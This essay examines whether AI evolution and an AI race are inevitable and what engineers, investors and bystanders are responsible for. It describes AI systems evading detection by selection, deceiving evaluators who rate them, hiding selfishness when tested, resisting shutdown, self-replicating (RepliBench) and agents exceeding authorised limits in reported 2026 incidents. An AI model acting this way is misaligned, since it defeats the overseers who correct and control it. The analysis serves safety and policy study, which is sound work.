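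Competition can also make products safer. Boudry and Friederich point to airlines, which must obey strict rules and compete for passengers who care about safety. Flying has become much safer over the decades. They say nuclear power has too, although critics predicted that competition would erode its standards. They concede that AI has more uses than a reactor, so regulators may not foresee every way it can fail, and that even its developers do not fully understand how it works. They answer that farmers bred animals and crops successfully long before anyone understood genes, although breeders occasionally produced poisonous potatoes.

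The comparison with airlines is weaker when an AI's fault is hard to see. A plane crash makes the news, and investigators can usually find the cause. An AI that misleads its users may cause harm for years without anyone tracing the harm to it.

Boudry and Friederich accept that a domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AIs for killing, just as people have bred dogs for fighting. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision and competed with each other for computing power and money.

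In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made much the same distinction. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, puts current methods of evolving AI in the breeder group, because people choose the tests and decide which versions to keep.

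There is good evidence that programs in an ecosystem could come to exploit one another. Müller and his co-authors, quoted in The NESS (2026), warn that selfish replication reliably produces cheating and parasitism even in very simple systems. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray filled a simulated computer with a self-copying program of 80 instructions and allowed random errors. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared. They could not copy themselves, so they used their neighbours' copying instructions.

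If people do most of the selecting, the outcome depends on what customers buy, what courts punish and what governments allow. People can change all of these, so accelerationists have less reason to treat the outcome as decided by nature. But AI could be dangerous without any Darwinian process. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." He means that an AI may resist being switched off simply because that would stop it from finishing its task.

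### Copying against removal

A simple model shows how human control and competition might work against each other. Suppose that 1 per cent of AI agents have a harmful trait that lets them make 20 per cent more copies than other agents each round. The ratio of harmful agents to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. If nobody intervenes, harmful agents are in the majority after 26 rounds.

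Now suppose people find and remove a fraction d of the harmful agents each round. The ratio then changes by a factor of

1.2 × (1 − d)

This is less than 1 when d is more than one-sixth, or about 17 per cent, and the trait then declines. If people remove 10 per cent, the trait still takes over, but only after 60 rounds. If they remove 20 per cent, its share falls to about 0.35 per cent after 26 rounds. The table gives the results for other advantages.

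| Copying advantage per round | Rounds until the trait has a majority, with no removal | Removal per round needed to make it decline |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | More than 4.8% |
| 20% | 26 | More than 16.7% |
| 100% | 7 | More than 50% |
| 900% | 2 | More than 90% |

Hendrycks thinks that selfish traits will have a large advantage and that competition will discourage people from removing them. Boudry and Friederich think that customers, regulators and courts can get these traits removed often enough to offset that advantage, and can even turn it into a disadvantage. Nobody has measured the advantage or the rate of removal for a trait such as deceptiveness, and both could change. A company that profits from a harmful trait has less reason to look for it.

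How long the change takes also depends on the length of a round. If each round is a new model and one comes out every three months, 26 rounds take six and a half years, which gives legislators some time to act. If agents copied themselves once a day, the same change would take 26 days.

The model assumes that all harmful agents are equally easy to find. But according to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, Müller and his co-authors expect any imperfect control to select for traits that escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one in a hundred harmful agents is better hidden at the start, and each round people remove 5 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest. The share of harmful agents falls from 1 per cent to about 0.14 per cent over the first sixteen rounds, so the policy seems to be working. But the better-hidden agents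 grow by 14 per cent a round, and after 71 rounds they are the majority of all agents.

### Selecting for what evaluators see

Belyaev could judge a fox's tameness by holding out his hand, and the fox didn't know that its chance of breeding depended on its reaction. An AI, however, might know that it was being tested. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI with this knowledge would hide its selfishness, but they say the objection is close to circular because it assumes the selfishness that selection is supposed to explain. They add that a Darwinian process would need many generations to produce such selfishness, each a little more selfish than the last, and the designers would have to fail to stop it throughout.

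Harris's model partly answers this, because it doesn't require AIs to start out selfish. Suppose people give computing power to the AIs they rate most highly, and an AI's rating is its real usefulness plus whatever it gains by misleading the people who rate it. An honest AI with a usefulness of 8 gets a rating of 8. An AI with a usefulness of 7 that gains 2 by misleading people gets a 9, so its descendants receive more computing power. An AI with a usefulness of 8 and the same gain from misleading people gets a 10. Selection therefore favours usefulness and deception together, even if the first misleading AI didn't intend to deceive anyone.

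Harris suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. This would help where such a task exists, but checking whether a year of business advice was good is much harder than checking whether a program sorts a list correctly. His model also leaves out how AIs might communicate with each other or adjust to what people do.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, give another reason breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If people then use the system ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

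They also argue that because society could collapse, people should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. That is a reason for caution even if Boudry is probably right, but it isn't evidence of how likely AIs are to go feral.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Customers do switch between AI developers, but not often. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that OpenAI's share of the market for models that businesses build into their own software had fallen from 50 per cent to 25 per cent since the end of 2023. It put Anthropic's share at 32 per cent. Only 11 per cent of the businesses it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Because customers often stay with their supplier when they upgrade, developers have some protection against losing them if they take longer over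 safety.

An incident at OpenAI shows how selection by users can favour a bad trait. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and endorsed foolish ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. The people who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it, and the company released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Harris's model predicts this kind of mistake, but people noticed the trait and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

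Removing the whole model was harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had become attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Hendrycks had predicted that people would resist the removal of charming AIs. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users' attachment delayed its removal but did not prevent it.

Developers can also reject a model before customers can choose it. If a company withheld a profitable model because it had failed safety tests, the company would be selecting against a dangerous trait despite commercial pressure. But a withheld model can still have descendants if its developer reuses its code, data or training methods, and some of those descendants might have the same fault.

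AI models have shown more ability to replicate themselves than tendency to do so. In April 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, 86 tasks that test the abilities an AI would need to spread without permission. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions it did that well in only 9 groups, and it struggled to keep copies running reliably. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The institute had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously, and thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

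Müller and his colleagues cite two preprints, from 2025 and 2026, as evidence that AI systems have already copied themselves, in one case without explicit instructions. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. During 2026, AI agents at more than one company also acted outside their authorised limits and gained access to other organisations' systems. These actions show that human control can fail, but they would amount to natural selection only if the agents left copies that inherited whatever had helped them evade control.

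A commenter on Boudry's newsletter pointed out that computer viruses and worms have been spreading since the 1980s without taking over the internet. This offers some reassurance that defenders can keep up with self-copying software. But Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so changes mostly come from the people who write them. An AI that could rewrite itself would not need a programmer to change it.

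### How to tell if selection has escaped human choice

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check AI systems for five properties:

- the ability to create new copies or instances without a person's help;
- changes to instructions, memory, tools or code that last and pass to later copies;
- ways of producing variants, such as rewriting or merging;
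- pressures that favour some variants, such as rewards, sales or success in avoiding detection;
- access to the outside world through web browsers, cloud computing, robots or office systems.

An ordinary office agent could already have the last four properties. It might keep notes for later versions, revise its own instructions and send emails, while its owner keeps whichever version works best. But without the first property, a person still decides whether to make more of it. Rana and Singh would prohibit AIs from independently obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves, and would require developers of the most important systems to record what each version inherited.

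The clearest sign that AIs had escaped human control would be a population of copies that nobody had decided to make and that kept running after people tried to shut them down. Identical copies of one escaped program might do a lot of damage, but they would not evolve. To show that natural selection was at work, investigators would need to find that the copies differed, that some lasted longer or spread faster because of those differences, and that later copies inherited them.

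Selection could also favour traits that developers did not choose, even in companies that still controlled every copy of their models. One sign would be a trait that became more common with each generation of models while developers were trying to remove it. For example, independent testers might find that models deceived their users in 1, then 1.2, then 1.4 per cent of cases, although developers had rejected every model they caught doing so. A falling rate would be harder to interpret, because the models might have become better at passing the test, so testers would have to compare it with complaints and accidents in ordinary use.

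A company might also keep a harmful trait on purpose because it sells. Boudry and Friederich would call this domestication by a bad breeder, while Hendrycks would say that the company had little choice. One way to tell who is right is to check whether companies that withhold unsafe models keep most of their customers. If they do, people are still choosing which traits survive. If such companies regularly go out of business and lose their customers to less careful ones, competition determines which traits survive, even though a person approves every release.

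## Whether the outcome is fixed, and what helping or standing aside changes

Even if people could choose which AI systems survive, they might be bound to choose badly or too late. Some accelerationists think AI will take over human work, or the world, whatever anyone does. If they are right, an engineer who builds it only brings about what would have happened anyway, and a citizen who opposes it wastes her time.

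### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, who also compares AIs to children, gave a compact version of this argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents gain resources and power.

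He concluded that AI, or humans enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now.

Sutton is right that nobody governs the world, but countries have restrained technologies anyway. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and together they have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers, helped by the fact that industry had substitutes. The ban on biological weapons is a worse precedent, because it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. A limit on AI would have one practical advantage, since a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print nearly all of the most advanced chips.

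Researchers will probably understand intelligence one day, though Sutton's argument doesn't establish when. Companies have already built powerful systems that they understand poorly, so AI could become dangerous well before researchers understand intelligence. If they understood it first, AI would probably be easier to control.

There is also no technical reason to expect progress to end at the human level. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through the birth canal, while a data centre has neither limit. But whether developers will stop depends partly on laws and choices. If countries can agree to restrain AI, they might be able to stop it short of superintelligence, so this step relies on the claim that nobody can coordinate.

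Intelligence is strongly linked to power across species, but much more weakly among humans. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists from the atomic bomb project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. The scientists' knowledge of the weapon gave them no say in its use, because power also comes from office, money and armies. A superintelligence might acquire all of these, depending on its goals and how much freedom people give it.

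Each of the four steps is plausible, but the conclusion is inevitable only if all of them are nearly certain. If each is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 66 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 41 per cent.

### Mechanize and the stream

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue more broadly that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, regardless of what it chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream that people can delay with barriers but can't stop from reaching the valley floor. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy.

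Much of their evidence is that inventors often reach the same idea independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of extracting aluminium without knowing of each other. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Isolated societies have also developed similar institutions and technology. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated farms, gridded streets, a monarch and tax officials, although the Aztecs' ancestors had been separated from his for more than 10,000 years.

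Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that few inventors are indispensable. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, because Héroult independently invented the same process. But nobody was trying to stop either man, so their case can't show whether people can refuse a technology. A list of inventions also leaves out everything people could have invented but didn't.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs, gives examples of technologies that societies did not pursue. He notes that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but built no carts, even though the Maya had paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Cars fill Mexico City today, so he expects his opponents to say that the wheel got there eventually. He answers that a theory that allows any amount of delay can't be tested. Still, wheeled transport arrived with the Spanish conquest,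 which fits Mechanize's warning about societies that fall behind, although smallpox and local allies helped Cortés far more than carts did.

Barnett and his co-founders also compare technology to evolution, which produced similar camera-like eyes in vertebrates and octopuses. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that a slight change to an early event would have sent evolution down a radically different path, and *Are technologies inevitable* asks whether the same is true of inventions. Both lineages evolved an eye with a lens and a retina, but the details differ, since the vertebrate eye has a blind spot where its nerve fibres leave and the octopus eye has none. The details of an invention can also depend on circumstances. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of gas because of the electric power industry's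 influence over consumers. Some form of advanced AI might therefore be inevitable even if no particular form is.

### Technologies that people have refused

Mechanize's founders acknowledge that the United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but they argue that this was easy because coal and gas did the same job. They think the proper test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them.

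That test gives a mixed result. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but as of 2026 only nine do. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Treaties and pressure greatly slowed the spread of the bomb, but nobody prevented its invention. With an uncontrollable superintelligence, a single builder might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

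The essay's other examples include American controls on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s as the software spread over the internet. Anyone could copy an encryption program onto a disk, but training a leading AI model takes a data centre that can use as much electricity as a city, which is much harder to hide. Once trained, though, the model is also a file that thieves can copy.

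Human cloning is the hardest case for Mechanize to explain, because people could probably have done it by now and have not. Barnett and colleagues answer that a clone takes decades to become useful, so countries have had little to gain from cheating. They conclude that people can't forgo a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Drago objects that no evidence could then count against the theory, since its defenders can say that any technology people decline didn't offer enough advantage. That is a little unfair, because one can often estimate the advantage beforehand. But few technologies have offered a quick and overwhelming advantage, and none of those was one that most experts thought might kill its owners, so history provides little evidence of how people would treat a technology with both features.

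Drago's favourite example of steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar panels while they were uncompetitive, and panels then became cheap. He also argues that the AI boom came from choices, such as Google's decision to publish the design behind today's language models and the donations that started OpenAI as a non-profit. He thinks those choices brought general AI decades closer. His evidence is that experts' forecasts of when it will arrive have shortened dramatically since 2020. This shows that progress was faster than they expected, but it doesn't show what caused it.

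Kulveit also criticises Mechanize's founders for assuming in the essay that humanity will always be bad at acting together. He grants that it is bad at this now, but argues that a civilisation that learned to act deliberately could choose which of the possible technologies to develop.

### "If we don't do it, China will"

Many Americans argue that AI development is inevitable because a rival would pursue it anyway. Common Dreams reports that opponents of a slowdown often say the United States must not let China develop superintelligence first. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

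The argument treats China's speed as fixed and America's as a choice. Officials in Beijing can use the same argument with the countries reversed. If each country is going fast because the other is, neither speed is fixed, and if one slowed down, the other might too. If the other didn't, the country that slowed down would lose its lead, but that is a risk to weigh against the risk from AI.

It isn't clear that China would refuse a limit on both sides. Beijing dismissed September's calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a Cold War playbook, but it was responding partly to an essay in which Dario Amodei called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told critics of a global pause that giving up on diplomacy early was "a loser attitude" and that China also worries about existential risk.

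### Why help something inevitable?

Mechanize's essay ends with a recruitment notice: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" Drago thinks this undermines the claim that full automation is inevitable. If it is coming regardless, the company doesn't need engineers to bring it about, and if the company does need them, their refusal could make a difference. He compares its founders to Marx, who called revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to start one.

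The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus dealt with a similar puzzle in the third century BC. Critics said that if fate had already decided whether a sick man would recover, he had no reason to call a doctor. Chrysippus replied that fate might have decided that he would recover by calling one. Likewise, AI might be certain to arrive because enough engineers will choose to build it.

This reply defends the prediction but gives nobody a reason to help. The police can be certain that some people will drive drunk on New Year's Eve, but that gives no driver a reason to do it. The reply also implies that the outcome depends on people's choices, whereas Mechanize's founders say it will be roughly the same whatever people choose.

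They have a better answer, which is that the outcome is inevitable but its timing can change. They accept that bans can delay a technology, and they want full automation sooner because they expect it to bring abundance and longer lives. Believing that an outcome is inevitable is consistent with trying to bring it about sooner, if the outcome is good.

But the reason to help is then the benefit, and inevitability adds only that refusing cannot prevent the outcome forever. If builders can bring AI forward by a year, opponents may be able to delay it by a year, and researchers could learn to control it in that time. The date of an inevitable event can matter a great deal, as it does with murder, which is wrong even though everyone dies eventually.

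How good the outcome will be may also be open. Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, is also a technological determinist, but he disputes Mechanize's promise of a better life. He argues that a government that no longer needed its citizens' labour would have less reason to treat them well, and they would have to rely on their rulers' kindness. A determinist who agreed with him would have good reason to work on who controls AI and what goals it has, but little reason to speed up its arrival.

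### Unconditional accelerationism

Drago's complaint doesn't apply to some followers of Nick Land's earlier work, because they don't ask anyone to help. Vincent Garton set out their position, unconditional accelerationism, in 2017. He thinks capitalism and social complexity are far too large for humans to direct, whether from the left or the right. In a passage quoted in Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, he says that the only legitimate answers to the question "What is to be done?" are "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go".

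Garton calls this "antipraxis", from praxis, the Marxist word for political action guided by theory. He denies that it means doing nothing, which he considers the most tedious answer. He says people may do whatever they find good or interesting, as long as they realise that the process mainly serves ends other than their own. Xenogothic, a blogger sympathetic to the idea, describes antipraxis as action outside established institutions such as political parties, and distinguishes it from Land's advice to do nothing.

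Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017) gives a reason to think collective steering must fail. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, built machines that changed their own settings until they reached a balance. Four linked machines with 25 settings each could reach one within seconds. By his calculation, a hundred fully linked machines would need far longer than the age of the universe, and a society has many more parts than that.

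The calculation assumes that every part must reach the right setting at once. Someone who tosses 100 coins together until they all land heads will need about 10³⁰ tosses on average. If she can leave the heads on the table and toss only the rest, she will need about eight. Ashby stressed that large systems can adapt when their parts settle separately. Similarly, governments could limit the largest AI training runs without first controlling the rest of society.

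Unconditional accelerationism also gives people no reason to build AI. "Do what thou wilt" permits campaigning for a ban as much as working at Mechanize. Garton would find the campaigner absurd because he thinks she can't succeed, but he has no grounds for saying she ought to stop.

### A race between two developers

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how a race can look inevitable to the people in it. Two AI developers each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each earns 3 and there is no chance of extinction. If one races alone, it earns 10, the other earns 1, and the chance of extinction is 10 per cent. If both race, each earns 5 and the chance is 15 per cent. Extinction is a fixed loss to each developer, so a developer's expected result is its earnings minus that loss multiplied by the chance of extinction.

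| What they do | If extinction costs 50 | If extinction costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 5 for the racer, −4 for the other | 0 for the racer, −9 for the other |
| Both race | −2.5 each | −10 each |

When extinction counts as a loss of 50, the developers are in the same trap as the pairs of animals in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so holding back alone would leave it worse off. Yet when both race, each ends up with −2.5 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had held back. The outcome depends on the rewards, which people can change. A penalty of slightly more than 2 for racing would make holding back the better choice for both.

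If extinction counts as a loss of 100, a developer does better by holding back, whatever the other one does. A developer that raced alone would win the prize of 10 and still be worse off than if nobody had raced. Grace's "Winning the power to lose" describes this situation, in which the winner gets something that harms it. In *We can prevent progress! Conceptual clarity, and inspiration from the FDA*, on her blog World Spirit Sock Puppet, she argues that AI is not clearly an arms race, because going fast may be bad even for a selfish competitor. She says people who act as if they are in a race may be wrong about the prize, like champions who play chess furiously at an event that gives its prizes for checkers.

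When the cost is between 70 and 80, each developer does best by copying the other. They will hold back if they trust each other and race if they don't, so a reliable way to check on each other could be enough to prevent a race.

How bad a developer considers extinction depends partly on whom it cares about. One of Grace's commenters, Noosphere89, argued that selfish people who think little about the distant future will join a race at risks that others find appalling. The model leaves out everyone who isn't a developer. A bystander with the same 50 to lose and no prize to win is worse off by 7.5 on average when both developers race.

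Another commenter, Knight Lee, observed that some people accept the risk of AI and race anyway because they dread what a rival would do with it. Suppose the payoff for losing to a rival is −10 instead of 1. Then even if the payoff for extinction is −100, a developer whose rival is racing gets −20 by holding back and −10 by racing. Fear of China can therefore turn a race that nobody should enter into one that each side enters unless it trusts the other.

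### Restraint in 2026

Developers' actions over the past year provide some evidence of whether they can stop. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model library Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after more incidents, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

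Companies in a fierce race have stopped for a while. But they did so after something had gone wrong, and they decided for themselves when it was safe to continue. These pauses are weak evidence that rivals could hold back together for years.

Amodei proposed something more lasting on September 12. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He wanted AI companies to admit outside evaluators, then the industry to coordinate, and finally countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and promised them permanent access like its employees have. Elon Musk said Amodei was right, but Trump refused to slow down.

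John Strand, a computer security specialist, told TechRadar that restrictions would not hold until the United States, China and the main AI companies were "all sitting at the same table". He recalled that in 1950 Szilard publicly described a cobalt bomb that might make the Earth uninhabitable, to show where the arms race could lead. Strand thinks one side will slow down only if it believes the other will too. That is true if each developer does best by doing what the other does. They would need penalties as well as trust if each would gain by cheating.

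The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed on September 29 has no such penalties, and no court can enforce it. Its outside auditors might still help companies trust each other. Talks between the United States and China might do the same for the two countries. Axios reported that they agreed in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a continuing dialogue. Neither country agreed to slow down.

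In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Common Dreams reports that he urged the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. He wanted companies to leave their "default path". The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it do so. Still, Wang's statement counts against the claim that all the leading developers regard the outcome as settled.

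Legislation could supply the missing penalties. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. A ban on superintelligence therefore looks unlikely soon, though voters could change that.

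### Killing and letting die

If people can affect the outcome, it matters morally whether they help to cause a disaster or merely allow it, though the philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that this difference has no importance in itself. He imagined two men who each want to inherit a young cousin's money. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones comes in to do the same, but sees the boy slip and hit his head, and stands by while he drowns. Jones seems just as wicked as Smith.

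Philippa Foot replied with cases in which the difference does seem to matter. A driver rushing to save five people may pass by one person who also needs help, but he may not run over somebody lying in the road, even if that is the only way to reach the five. If Foot is right, the lives AI might save do not simply cancel out the lives its builders put at risk. People impose small risks on each other all the time, for instance by driving, but a developer who thought the chance of extinction was 10 per cent could hardly claim his risk was of that kind.

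Lobbying against safety laws is harder to classify. Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, discusses a Dutch boy who holds back a flood by plugging a leaking dike with his finger. If the boy gets tired and leaves, he lets the flood happen, but if a stranger drags him away, the stranger seems to have flooded the town. On this account, a legislator who gives up on her own safety bill allows whatever harm follows, while a donor who pays to remove a safeguard that others have built does something closer to causing it, provided the safeguard would have worked.

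### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

An engineer may reply that AI would be just as dangerous without him. Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits raid the village, and each takes one villager's bowl. Later the bandits develop scruples, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but all of them still go hungry. Glover thought it absurd to say that the bandits now did no harm, and concluded that people should count even imperceptible fractions of a harm.

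Suppose that 5,000 engineers together raise the chance of extinction by five percentage points. The expected death toll is 410 million, or 82,000 per engineer if divided equally. If 95 per cent of what one engineer does would have happened without him, he still adds about 4,100 expected deaths. These figures are illustrations too, but making "almost no difference" to a risk this large can still mean thousands of expected deaths.

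The same reasoning applies to benefits. An engineer who says somebody else would have built the dangerous system can't also take full credit for the cures it finds, since somebody else would have found those too.

Bernard Williams described a more difficult case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family, is offered a job in a laboratory that makes chemical and biological weapons. He hates such weapons, but if he refuses, another man will take the job and do it with more zeal. A simple count of consequences favours accepting. Williams thought this reasoning was too hasty, because it treats George's deepest convictions as just one more item to add up.

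Many people at AI companies defend their work as George might have, by saying that careful people should do it instead of reckless ones. The defence has some force if they make AI safer or develop it more slowly than their replacements would. It doesn't cover someone who joins for that reason and then works as hard as he can on making AI more powerful.

### An engineer, an investor and a bystander

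A leading engineer is probably harder to replace than he thinks. Drago points to Meta's reported offer of more than a billion dollars to one researcher, and companies don't pay that for somebody they could easily replace. An engineer who leaves can also influence what others do. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and told the BBC that everyone could die if AI did not slow down. Amodei, Altman and Musk called for restraint soon afterwards, although Coxon's resignation may not have been the cause. An engineer who expects AI to end human life therefore has a strong reason to stop building it, while one who thinks the risk is tiny can reasonably continue.

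An investor's money is easier to replace than an engineer's skill. Someone who buys existing shares in an AI company pays the previous owner, and the company gets nothing directly. Buying new shares does fund the company, but if other investors are waiting to buy them, the company will raise nearly the same amount without any one investor. An investor's refusal matters more when a company is young and few people believe in it. A large shareholder may achieve more by staying and demanding safety conditions, but only if she is prepared to lose money when the company refuses.

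Bystanders are less responsible, since they neither build AI nor pay for it. Most could do very little alone, and someone caring for a sick parent may have better uses for her time than AI policy. But believing that others will act is a poor reason to do nothing. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening.

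A bystander who justifies standing aside by saying that resistance is futile has to be very sure that it is. Suppose that a campaign by a million people has only a 1 per cent chance of success, and that success would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average the campaign would save 820,000 lives, or nearly one per participant. Any deaths from delayed cures would have to be subtracted. A bystander who expects AI to do more good than harm has a reason to oppose the campaign, but one who expects more harm than good can't justify staying out of it by saying that it will probably fail.
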